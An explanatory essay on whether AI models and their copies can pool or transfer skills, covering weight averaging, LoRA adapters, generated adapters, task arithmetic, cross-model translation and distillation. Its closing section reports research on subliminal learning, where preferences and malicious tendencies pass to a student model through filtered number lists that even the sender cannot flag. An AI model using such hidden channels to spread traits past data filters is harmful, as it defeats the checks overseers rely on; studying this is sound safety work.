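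Researchers often picture good solutions as lying in basins, with regions of high error between them. Averaging is safe while the copies remain in one basin, which is why they start from the same weights and regularly return to shared weights. When Douillard and colleagues trained copies on different kinds of text, each copy seemed to settle in a different basin towards the end of training. The averaged model still did well, so the basins were probably close together. The researchers also note that averaging only once, at the end, gives worse results than exchanging changes throughout training.

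Larger models seem to tolerate long gaps better. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps and found that lengthening the gap raised loss less in larger models.

We can use these results to check Bostrom's example of a billion copies that synchronise every hour. Charles's team estimated that one training step would take about 26 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights and 20 seconds for one with 671 billion. An hour would therefore contain about 140 to 180 steps, well below the 500 that DiLoCo's copies took between synchronisations. Bandwidth would not be a serious obstacle either. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could send its changes over a link of 5 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes.

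With a billion copies, averaging would reduce whatever only one copy had learned to a billionth of its strength, so Bostrom's copies could not all know what any one of them learned in the previous hour. His description does work if we take the word "databases" literally. Adding a record to a database leaves the other records unchanged, so each copy could add one without diluting the rest. But each copy would have to look up that knowledge, and the copies would still need another way to share skills that exist only in their weights.

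### Whether each copy learns enough to be worth pooling

In May 2023 the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected that running many copies in parallel helps little if each copy learns little from an experience. People can often remember a fact after hearing it once, but language models usually need much more repetition, as Allen-Zhu and Li found when they trained models on invented biographies.

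How much pooling helps depends on whether the copies encounter the same fact repeatedly. If a person needs to hear a fact once and a model needs to read it 100 times, a thousand copies that each read at the person's speed would learn common facts ten times faster than the person. If the fact appears only once, in one copy's conversation with one user, the other 999 copies don't help the model learn it.

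The DiLoCo experiments give Huszár some support. Going from one copy to eight reduced perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Adding 56 more copies, for a total of 64 that together read eight times as much text, reduced it only to 14.96. The model had 150 million weights and may have had little room left to improve, so a larger one might have benefited more.

Learning by trial and error can be even less efficient. Developers now train models to write software and solve mathematical problems by having them make many attempts and reinforcing the successful ones. If the only feedback is whether an attempt passed or failed, it carries at most 1 bit of information, even if the model worked for a whole day. Parallel copies are very useful because they can make thousands of attempts at once, but so many attempts are needed only because the model learns so little from each one.

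Other recent methods get more from a single experience. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes. The model read a short passage, wrote out what followed from it, and trained on these notes. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% when it trained only on the passage itself. But when it trained on one passage after another, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones.

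Hinton has also described a faster way to learn in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Its learning rule could, in principle, change all the weights in one step so that every layer responds to a single example exactly as intended. He had not yet used it this way, and he tested it only on small networks.

Huszár's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but it still applies to experiences that happen only once. Methods that learn more from one example help the copy that had the experience, but averaging still dilutes the result. That copy would therefore do better to send the others its notes than its weight changes.

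### Whether models in use learn from their users

The weights of the main chatbots in use in 2026 stay fixed between versions, whatever users type. Anything the model picks up during a conversation is in its KV cache or in written notes. So although Hinton's argument might suggest otherwise, such a chatbot with a million users doesn't learn from a million conversations at once.

Developers use conversations to train later models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can train on consumers' chats unless the consumer has turned this off. A correction someone makes today might therefore influence a model released months later, if the developer selects that chat for training and enough other people make similar corrections.

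Developers have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. They test a model before release, and a model that changed with every conversation would soon differ from the one they tested. Users could also teach it falsehoods on purpose, and one person's private information might turn up in another person's answers.

Phone keyboards come closer to what Hinton describes. Google has used federated learning to improve the next-word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard. Phones train copies of a small model on what their owners type, and a server averages the changes. The method suits this task because millions of people use the same common phrases, but it would not work for teaching everyone's keyboard a name that only one user types.

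Some companies update larger models quickly from use, but they pool the experience before any model learns from it. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It records which suggestions users accept or reject, trains a central model on these records, and releases new versions several times a day. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The copies that serve users never merge their weights with one another, and all of them receive the central model's new weights.

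## Storing a single skill as a separate file

Copies that average their weights share everything their training changed, so nobody has to identify which changes encode French. Sending only French is harder, because someone has to separate it from everything else the sender has learned. This is the fourth premise of the argument. No one can reliably cut a skill out of a finished language model, so developers usually keep new learning separate from the old weights from the start.

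### How an adapter stores a skill

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left a layer's weights W unchanged and added the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, B and A:

W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, the adapter holds 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the number in W. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, so it can be added to W. The number 16 is the adapter's rank.

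For an input x, the layer computes Wx as before and adds BAx. The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16 scores, and B turns each score into a change across the layer's 4,096 outputs. One score might measure how much the text resembles a contract, and its column in B might push the output towards formal French, although the scores in a real adapter seldom have such a clear meaning. The adapter can make only 16 independent kinds of change in this layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, could make 4,096.

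This restriction did little harm to performance in the original tests. On a standard set of English-language tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 91.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.3 with an adapter of 4.7 million numbers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

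An adapter therefore only partly meets the fourth premise. The new skill is in its own file, and removing the file restores the original model exactly. But the file also contains everything else the adapter learned in training. An adapter trained on French contracts would probably pick up their tone and typical length, and perhaps their drafters' mistakes.

### Loading different skills into one running model

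One way for a program to use an adapter is to add its product BA to W before the model runs, which adds no time per token. To change skills, the program subtracts BA and adds another adapter's product. All the requests the model is handling at once then have to use the same skill.

Alternatively, the program can keep the adapters separate. Suppose one user wants a French contract checked, another wants a medical note written and a third wants help with algebra. The program computes Wx for all three requests together, then adds a different BAx to each. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), widely used serving programs already do this, so one copy of the base model can support many specialised versions at the same time.

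Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parametric Skills* that changing skills in the middle of a task has a drawback. The keys and values in the KV cache depend on the weights that produced them. If a model reads a 200-page contract and then loads a French adapter, its KV cache for the contract was computed without the adapter, and it may have to read the contract again.

### What fits in a small file

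Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank learned as well from each example as ordinary fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly once they reached their capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept pace.

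The choice of which weights to adapt also matters. Hu's team adapted only the attention weights, which a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by adapting the other large tables in each layer, which hold most of the weights. An adapter for those tables with 0.24 billion numbers outperformed one for the attention weights with 0.25 billion.

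A rank-1 adapter covering every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers. If each number can store 2 bits, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for model weights, the adapter could hold roughly 6 million bits, ten times the information in a 200-page contract. The file would take up 6 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full set of changed weights. When a model has learned very little, sending an adapter therefore avoids most of the waste of sending the full set.

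What a model learns by trial and error can be stored in even less space. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At 1 bit per attempt, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the results, and a rank-1 adapter did as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The model's ability to reason through a long proof may depend on billions of weights, but the change that makes it use this ability more reliably can fit in a few megabytes.

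A LoRA adapter is too small to hold a large body of new knowledge. Suppose a model has never seen French and trains on 10 billion tokens of it. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising typical training text takes up to about 1 bit per token, or 10 billion bits here. A rank-16 adapter for the Llama model has about 44 million numbers and could store perhaps 88 million bits. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because learning a language requires much less than memorising every sentence. But researchers agree that LoRA does worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the new training resembles the model's original training.

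Kurzweil's French example is therefore a hard case for a small adapter. An adapter that makes a model write good French contracts can be a tiny separate file because most of the skill is still in the base model, which already knows French and a good deal of law. The adapter depends on that knowledge, just as the sentence "This contract is governed by French law" is useful only to a reader who already knows something about French law.

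### Generating an adapter from a description or a document

Training an adapter usually takes a set of examples and many training steps. Researchers have recently replaced this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained one to produce an adapter from a short description of a task in a single pass.

Charakorn and colleagues first trained the hypernetwork on existing adapters for nine tasks, and the adapters it regenerated performed as well as the originals. Sakana AI, the company where they worked, describes the compression as lossy in its summary, *Text-to-LoRA*, so adapters with different numbers can evidently provide much the same skill. The hypernetwork also produced useful adapters for unfamiliar tasks, and these improved as it was trained on more tasks.

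A task description mostly has to bring out something the model can already do. Storing a document is harder, as *SHINE* (2026) explains, because its facts may be new to the model or contradict what the model learned earlier.

The usual way to put a document into a model's weights is a form of distillation. One copy of the model answers questions while it can read the document, and another copy trains to give the same answers without it. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork on millions of passages to produce the resulting weight changes directly. They tested it on a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The percentages below are relative to the same model's score when it can read the document.

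| Questions about | Generated adapter | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages (SQuAD, 100 examples) | 87% in 0.09 seconds | 65% in 631 seconds |
| Linked facts in long texts (2WikiMultihopQA) | 86% in 0.2 seconds | 75% in 465 seconds |
| Long documents in several fields (MultiFieldQA) | 48% in 0.2 seconds | 53% in 431 seconds |
| Research papers (QASPER) | 53% in 0.2 seconds | 48% in 410 seconds |

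The gain in speed is very large, although the times exclude training the hypernetwork. On two of the three long-document tests, the model performed only about half as well with the adapter as it did when reading the document. Charakorn's team acknowledges that ordinary distillation would probably outperform the hypernetwork if it were trained on hundreds or thousands of questions per document. When they tried a different base model, Mistral-7B, neither method stored much from long documents, and they could not explain why.

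Two teams have applied the same approach to skills, generating adapters from written instructions like those AI agents consult while they work. Both tested their adapters on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it away. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model with 8 billion weights completed 57% of the chores with no instructions, 76% with the instructions in its input, 91% after ordinary LoRA training and 93% with a generated adapter.

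*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for generated adapters over ordinary training. On one set of chores, generated adapters scored 74%, adapters trained separately for each skill scored 46%, and the unmodified model scored 44%. But the separate adapters were trained on only 237 demonstrations, split among five skills. Zhao's results suggest that ordinary training does nearly as well with enough data.

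The benefit is smaller on harder tasks. On SkillEval, which tests a coding agent on longer tasks, Zhao's generated adapters raised a 9-billion-weight model's score from 60.2 without instructions to 63.1. A 4-billion-weight model scored 58.6 without instructions, 57.8 with generated adapters and 61.4 after ordinary LoRA training.

These systems still lose what language fails to convey, because the hypernetwork has only the text to work from. If a written guide to negotiation leaves out how an experienced negotiator senses that the other side is bluffing, the generated adapter can't contain that skill unless the base model or the hypernetwork has learned it elsewhere. A file can carry tacit skill only if the training included examples of someone using the skill. Generated adapters are better understood as a fast way to absorb a text. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit the adapters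 as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when a model needs them.

### Adding and subtracting skills

A receiver usually needs more than one skill at once. Checking a French contract, for example, takes French, law and arithmetic. If each skill is in its own file, someone has to combine the files.

A simple way to store a skill separately is as a task vector, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Adding a task vector τ to the base model's weights W₀ gives the model the skill. Adding two task vectors (W₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) should give it both skills, and subtracting one (W₀ − τ) should make it worse at whatever the training taught. In practice, researchers multiply the vectors by a number, often below 1, to control their strength. The weight change BA in a LoRA adapter is also a task vector, stored in compressed form.

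Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tested these operations in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. They also combined task vectors for recognising eight different kinds of images by adding them together. A model with two of these skills kept about 99% of the accuracy of separate specialised models, and a model with all eight kept about 91%.

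Skills interfere partly because they use the same weights. If French training raises one weight by 0.04 and legal training lowers it by 0.03, adding the changes raises it by only 0.01, which is wrong for both skills. Prateek Yadav and colleagues reduced this interference in *TIES-Merging* (2023). Their method discards the smallest changes, finds the direction, up or down, with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In later work on models of up to 64 billion weights, Yadav's team found that larger models could combine skills with less loss of performance.

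Skills can also interfere with tasks they have nothing to do with, as the unrelated updates did with the news about the closed bridge. Suppose each skill shifts the model's answer by 1 on its own task and by 0.1, up or down at random, on every other task. With about a hundred skills, the unwanted shifts typically add up to a shift as large as the wanted one. If they all go in the same direction, this happens with only eleven skills.

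How well skills combine therefore depends on how much their adapters have in common. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters fine-tuned on different documents are almost at right angles, so their effects overlap little. Generated adapters point in more similar directions. In the *LatentSkill* experiments, adapters for different household chores had a similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The similarity between chore adapters and web-search adapters was still at least 0.91.

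Adding two such adapters at full strength is nearly the same as doubling the strength of one, which can severely harm performance. *LatentSkill* tested a single adapter at different strengths and found that the success rate on chores rose from 44% with no adapter to 74% at 0.6 times full strength, then fell to 23% at 1.2 times.

The team got better results by dividing each skill's instructions into parts, such as general advice, warnings about common mistakes and steps specific to the task. They generated an adapter for each part and, when combining skills, added the adapters for shared parts only once. On 31 chores that involved examining an object under a lamp, the adapter for that skill succeeded 21 times. Adding a second skill's whole adapter reduced this to 20, while combining the two skills part by part raised it to 25. The sample is small, and the method works only if someone can identify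 what the skills share.

Zhao's team compared several ways to combine skills on tasks that required two or three of them:

| Method | Score on two-skill tasks | Score on three-skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 39.8 | 53.5 |
| Averaging the adapters | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| Joining the adapters end to end, which adds their effects | 42.7 | 55.2 |
| Joining the written instructions, then generating one adapter | 47.3 | 57.9 |

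Joining the adapters kept about 40% of the benefit of joining the instructions, and averaging three adapters was no better than using none. These figures are rough, because the score without skills varied by about 5 points between runs, but they suggest that two finished skill files combine less well than two texts, which a hypernetwork can process together and reconcile. For documents, Yang's team combined the hypernetwork's intermediate numbers before it turned them into weights, and this consistently worked better than merging the finished adapters.

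Training can also prepare adapters to be combined. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long text into pieces, generates an adapter for each and joins the adapters end to end. In one test, Charakorn's team hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. The model recalled it almost perfectly with 40 adapters joined, although the hypernetwork that generates them was trained with at most eight. Recalling one number is much easier than using 40 skills, but the result shows that interference between adapters depends on more than how many are combined.

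However, even one irrelevant adapter can worsen a model's answers. When Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model general questions, its score fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to make adapters suited only to questions about the stored text. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop, so the cause is probably how they trained the hypernetwork.

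### Whether minds could share nearly all their skills

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploads that outsource most of their abilities. An upload that needed to do its accounts could hire an arithmetic module from a specialist company instead of learning arithmetic. Sotala's extreme case, a population with very few shared skill modules, comes from this essay.

Skills look easy to distribute in current systems. A rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model takes up about 88 megabytes, so ten thousand of them would fit in about 880 gigabytes, and any copy of the model could load one in moments. If a developer trains an adapter for writing French contracts on one copy, every other copy can use it the same day.

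But the adapters are small only because every copy already contains the same large base model. The base model is the module that supplies most of the skills, and nobody can divide it neatly into French, law and arithmetic. A population of AI systems could therefore rely on very few modules, in the sense that all its members run on one or two base models. Chatbots already work in nearly this way, but it is closer to sharing whole minds than to sharing separate skills.

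Hiring a module, as in Bostrom's example, avoids interference because the module runs separately and returns a result. This works well for arithmetic, where the question and answer are short and exact, and language models already use calculators and other programs this way. It works much less well for negotiation, because a negotiator has to combine language, law and a judgement of the other person in every sentence. Separate modules would have to exchange intermediate results continually, and the speed and accuracy of that exchange would limit the whole mind's performance.

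Installing the skills avoids the exchange but brings back the problem of merging them. The largest gains in the experiments came from using one suitable adapter at a time, and *LatentSkill* gave its model the correct skill instead of making it choose. Zhao's team tried to build up a single shared adapter by blending in a new skill after each success. The score on single-skill tasks rose from 46.9 to 56.5, compared with 53.2 when the model only revised its instructions for the task at hand. They describe this as a small-scale test and leave open whether accumulated skills would interfere with one another over a longer period.

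A shared library would also need upkeep, because an adapter depends on the activations of the model it was trained in, as *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) moved adapters to a newer version of the same base model, and average accuracy on common-sense tests fell from 84% to 69%.

Bostrom's scenario is therefore plausible for narrow skills with clear inputs and outputs, and for minds that share a base model. For skills used in combination, the evidence favours teaching them together to one model over assembling them from separate files.

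## Moving a skill between models that are built differently

When Gu and colleagues moved adapters from the language model Qwen2 to its successor, Qwen2.5, average accuracy fell, but the results varied widely between tests. Accuracy rose from 79% to 84% on hard science questions. It fell from 93% to 35% on a test of choosing how a described scene will probably continue, and from 73% to 18% on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

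An adapter for mathematics scored 81% on school word problems when used with Qwen2 but 40% with Qwen2.5. A new adapter trained on Qwen2.5 scored 85%.

Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 have the same design, but models from different companies usually differ in the number and size of their layers, and often divide text into tokens differently. The argument's last premise, that the receiver can use what arrives, is hardest to satisfy between models like these.

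### Why one network's weights mean nothing to another

The difficulty appears even in a network with two hidden units, the places in a layer that each hold one activation. Suppose the network takes a single number, x, and the function f replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = f(x), h₂ = f(−x), y = 3h₁ + 5h₂

The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of −2 gives 10.

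Another network has the same two units in the opposite order:

h₁ = f(−x), h₂ = f(x), y = 5h₁ + 3h₂

Both networks give the same output for every input, but their weights differ at every position.

Suppose the first network learns to give 8 instead of 6 for an input of 2. It can do this by raising the weight on h₁ from 3 to 4, so its task vector is +1 at that position. Adding an exact copy of this task vector to the second network raises its weight on h₁ from 5 to 6. The second network still gives 6 for an input of 2, so it hasn't gained the new skill, and it now wrongly gives 12 instead of 10 for an input of −2.

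A layer with 4,096 hidden units can hold them in 4,096! different orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. Training normally starts from random weights, so each unit's role is largely random. The 500th unit might respond to French in one model and to lists of ingredients in another. One model may also use a single unit for something that another spreads over forty, in which case no reordering would make the two match exactly.

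### An old argument about brains

Writers on uploading raised the same problem long before anyone had adapters. In June 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, discussed whether uploads could install a doctorate or a lifetime of piano practice. Max More objected that people usually assumed they could without arguing for it.

Anders Sandberg (1997), in *advantages of uploading*, agreed and gave two reasons for doubt. First, a brain stores memories across widely connected networks of neurons, so a pianist's skill is mixed with memories of the piano teacher and of childhood. Second, no two brains have the same neurons or the same fine structure, and even identical twins' brains differ noticeably at larger scales. Sandberg compared moving a skill to translating a book into a language that lacks many of the words, but thought moving a skill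 was probably many orders of magnitude harder.

Bostrom made a similar argument about brain implants in *Superintelligence*. He argued that brains have no standard format for storing ideas because each one develops its own way of representing them. The meaning of an idea probably depends on patterns across large, overlapping groups of neurons, so an implant could not read it from one place and write it to another.

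Both arguments apply to language models, and the example with two hidden units shows that Sandberg's second problem remains even when the skill is a change to a single number. But researchers can record every activation in a model, run the same million sentences through two models and compare the results, and undo any change that fails. None of this is possible with a living brain, though it would be with an upload. The private format therefore rules out direct copying, but translation may still be possible.

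Sandberg suggested two ways around the problem. One was "compressed training", in which an outside system teaches the receiving brain quickly while monitoring and modifying it. The other was a "neural lingua franca", perhaps an extra lobe identical in every upload, so that the information in it could move easily between uploads. AI researchers have since developed versions of both, as well as methods that translate the weights directly.

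### Translating the weights

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, reordering the units in one makes the networks match. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues compared each unit in one network with every unit in the other, found the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and reordered one network accordingly. They could then average the weights of two separately trained image classifiers with almost no increase in error, provided the networks were much wider than usual.

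This method matches each unit to exactly one unit in the other network, so both networks need the same number of units. *Transport and Merge* (2026) relaxes this requirement for language models by using optimal transport, which can match one unit to a weighted mixture of several. It computes the matches from the two models' activations on a small set of inputs.

Other researchers translate only the adapter. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, do this without any text or further training:

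1. Take the corresponding layer in each base model and find the 320 strongest directions in its weights. Each has an input direction, a pattern of activations that the layer responds to, and an output direction, the pattern it produces in response.
2. Calculate one table of numbers that turns the sender's input directions into the receiver's, and another that does the same for the output directions.
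3. Describe the adapter's change to the layer as a combination of the sender's directions.
4. Rebuild that combination from the receiver's directions and save the result as an adapter for the receiver.

The process takes less than 20 minutes on one modest graphics card. In effect, it pairs the sender's strongest direction with the receiver's strongest, the second with the second, and so on. Because it uses no text, it cannot check whether two paired directions relate to the same subject.

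Xia's team tested the method on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. These are some of the results:

| Receiver and test | No adapter | Translated adapter | Adapter trained on the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, hard science questions | 71.4% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, hard science questions | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, continuing a scene | 56.6% | 56.7% | 60.9% |
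| Qwen2.5-1.5B, continuing a scene | 49.8% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

Xia and colleagues report that translated adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.85% over the unmodified receiver, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained on the receiver. But the sixteen results they list average 0.67% for translated adapters and 1.32% for trained ones. The first two rows of the table account for about four fifths of the total gain from translation, and in twelve of the sixteen cases the translated adapter changed accuracy by no more than 0.3%. Training on the receiver didn't help much either, so there was little skill to transfer in these tests. Training helped most with LLaMA on continuing a scene, where translation delivered only about 2% of the gain from training.

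*LoRA-X* (2025) makes adapters easier to translate by restricting them during training to their base model's strongest directions. Dinh and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with existing ordinary adapters. Someone would have to retrain them under the restriction, often using data their makers never released.

Dinh's own system, GRAFT, runs the same sentences through both base models and uses the resulting activations to calculate a table, T, that turns the receiver's activations into something close to the sender's. GRAFT inserts T before the adapter's A, so the adapter computes BATx instead of BAx. The same T works for every adapter that moves between those two models.

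GRAFT then trains the translated adapter further on the receiver, so the translation gives the receiver a head start on a skill. Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also handles images. On ten text tasks, adapters trained from random numbers averaged 82.2% accuracy, and those trained from a translated adapter averaged 83.3% after the same number of passes through the data. In one of the four task orders, the team also tried starting from untranslated adapters, which reached 83.0%, compared with 83.7% for translated ones.

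The benefit is small even though the two models are closely related. They use the same tokens and their language layers correspond one to one, which GRAFT needs to compare activations. Moving an adapter to a model from another family, such as Llama, would first require a way to match the two models' tokens and layers.

A task vector file has too few numbers to fit a receiver with larger layers. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that filling the gaps with zeros made a wider image model much worse. When the researchers aligned the two models using only ten examples, the translated task vector improved the receiver. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) also found consistent improvements for image models of different widths.

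### Sending a direction instead of a set of weights

Some methods transfer much less than an adapter and get larger gains. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a skill in a model's activations. They ran the same questions through two versions of a small Qwen model, one from before it was trained to reason about mathematics and one from after. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's to get a direction for each layer. They then translated these directions for a larger Qwen model and added them to its activations as it ran.

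Transferring a skill from a model with 4 billion weights to one with 14 billion raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 61.1% to 71.3%, without any training of the larger model. Additional training by the larger model's developer had raised its accuracy only to 67.8%.

However, the receiver probably already had most of the skill. Balasubramanian and colleagues found larger gains when the receiver already had more of the skill, and concluded that their method brings out dormant abilities. A direction has only a few thousand numbers per layer, so it is even less able than a small adapter to teach French to a model that has never seen any. Most of this evidence comes from models in the same family, and the team describes its tests across families as preliminary.

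*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares this kind of transfer directly with language. The researchers trained a soft prompt, a short list of numbers placed before a model's input instead of an instruction in words, that helped Qwen3-VL-8B find particular kinds of objects in images. When they loaded the same numbers into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, its performance improved on 13 of 20 image collections and got worse on 7.

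The researchers also had the original model describe its soft prompt in words and gave the newer model that description. The raw numbers worked better on 18 of the 20 collections. This is good evidence that putting a soft prompt into words can lose something useful, even when the receiver isn't a copy of the sender. But the average improvement from the raw numbers was only 0.8 points, because the losses cancelled much of the gains.

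### Whether large models come to represent the world alike

Translation would be easier if models naturally developed similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that they do. It argues that as models improve, their activations for the same things grow more alike, even if one model learned from images and the other from text. The models would be approaching the same picture of the world because they all learn about the same world.

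*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size had distorted the evidence. Many similarity measures rise when layers are wider, even if the activations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs to compare, while two with 100 layers each have 10,000, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

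Gröger's team corrected for this by shuffling the pairs. Researchers normally compare the two models' activations for the same item, such as a photograph of a dog and its caption. The team also matched items at random many times, recorded the scores that arose by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The apparent convergence in the models' overall arrangement of items then largely disappeared.

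Models still agreed about which items are neighbours after the correction. To measure this agreement, a researcher can give two models the same 1,000 items, list the ten items closest to each one in each model, and count how many items the matching lists share. Two unrelated models would share about 1% (10/999) by chance. Real models shared significantly more, but did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement about neighbours still grows clearly with model size after the correction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure shared neighbours.

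Two models may both place "contract" close to "agreement" and "invoice", yet position law very differently in relation to cooking and football. Shared neighbours could help a translator find roughly equivalent concepts, but they do not guarantee that one table of numbers, like the one in GRAFT, can translate every activation accurately. Translation may work better between two language models that learned from similar text, because much of the evidence for and against convergence comes from comparing language models with image models.

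### Teaching the receiver through the sender's outputs

In distillation, the receiver trains to give the same outputs as the sender and develops its own weights for doing so. It never uses the sender's weights, so it avoids their private format. Hinton says people want a trained network for its function, the way it turns inputs into outputs, and that a different machine can learn approximately the same function.

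The receiver learns more if it sees the sender's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a model that knows French reads "Le contrat prend effet" ("The contract takes effect") and has to predict the next word, which comes before a date. It gives "le" a probability of 70%, "au" 28% and "en" 0.1%. A receiver that sees only the answer "le" learns that "le" is possible here. The probabilities also show that "au" is a common alternative and that "en" is almost certainly wrong.

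During distillation, the receiver adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the sender's probability for each possible token v, and q(v) is the receiver's. If the receiver learns from text alone, p is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others, so only one term remains. It could still learn from text that "au" appears 28% of the time, but it would need roughly 500 examples of this sentence to estimate the figure to within about two percentage points. The sender's probabilities give the figure exactly in one example.

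Hinton's explanation is that the probabilities the sender gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. A model that confuses a penalty clause with a compensation clause, but never with a delivery address, has learned something about what the two clauses have in common. A receiver that matches those probabilities will tend to treat unfamiliar clauses much as the sender does.

In another version of distillation, the receiver writes the text and the sender gives its probabilities for each next token in that text, so the receiver gets corrections for its own mistakes. This is close to Sandberg's "compressed training".

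People can also use distillation to move an adapter. In *Trans-LoRA* (2024), the sender uses its adapter to write examples of a task, a second model filters out poor ones, and the receiver trains a new adapter on the rest. The method works between model families, but according to Xia and colleagues it takes about as long as training the original adapter. The generated examples may also miss parts of the original training data.

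Distillation is therefore the most dependable way to transfer a skill between unlike models, but it is much slower than copying a file. To acquire French, for example, the receiver has to train on another model's French and cannot load the skill in 40 seconds. It can still learn much faster than a person, and from better information than ordinary text provides.

### When outputs carry more than the intended lesson

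Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Nature published in 2026. They instructed a model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the base model on them. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

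The team found the same effect with harmful behaviour. Receivers that trained on numbers from a malicious model were more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that this happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones associated with a trait.

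A short calculation shows why a shared base makes this possible. Suppose the sender and receiver both start with weights W, and the sender's love of owls changes its weights by a small amount, τ. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On the number lists, the sender's outputs then differ from the receiver's by about Jτ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the receiver's weights by ηJᵀJτ, where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step goes in the same direction as τ, multiply the two together:

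τ · (ηJᵀJτ) = η|Jτ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the receiver away from the sender's change. Unless the outputs are identical, the step moves the receiver at least slightly towards the sender, whatever the training data is about. The calculation doesn't guarantee this for a receiver with a different base, because its weights and J are different.

The calculation doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer, and in experiments the amount varies greatly. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", places where senders with different preferences would have written different numbers. When the researchers left these tokens out of the training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

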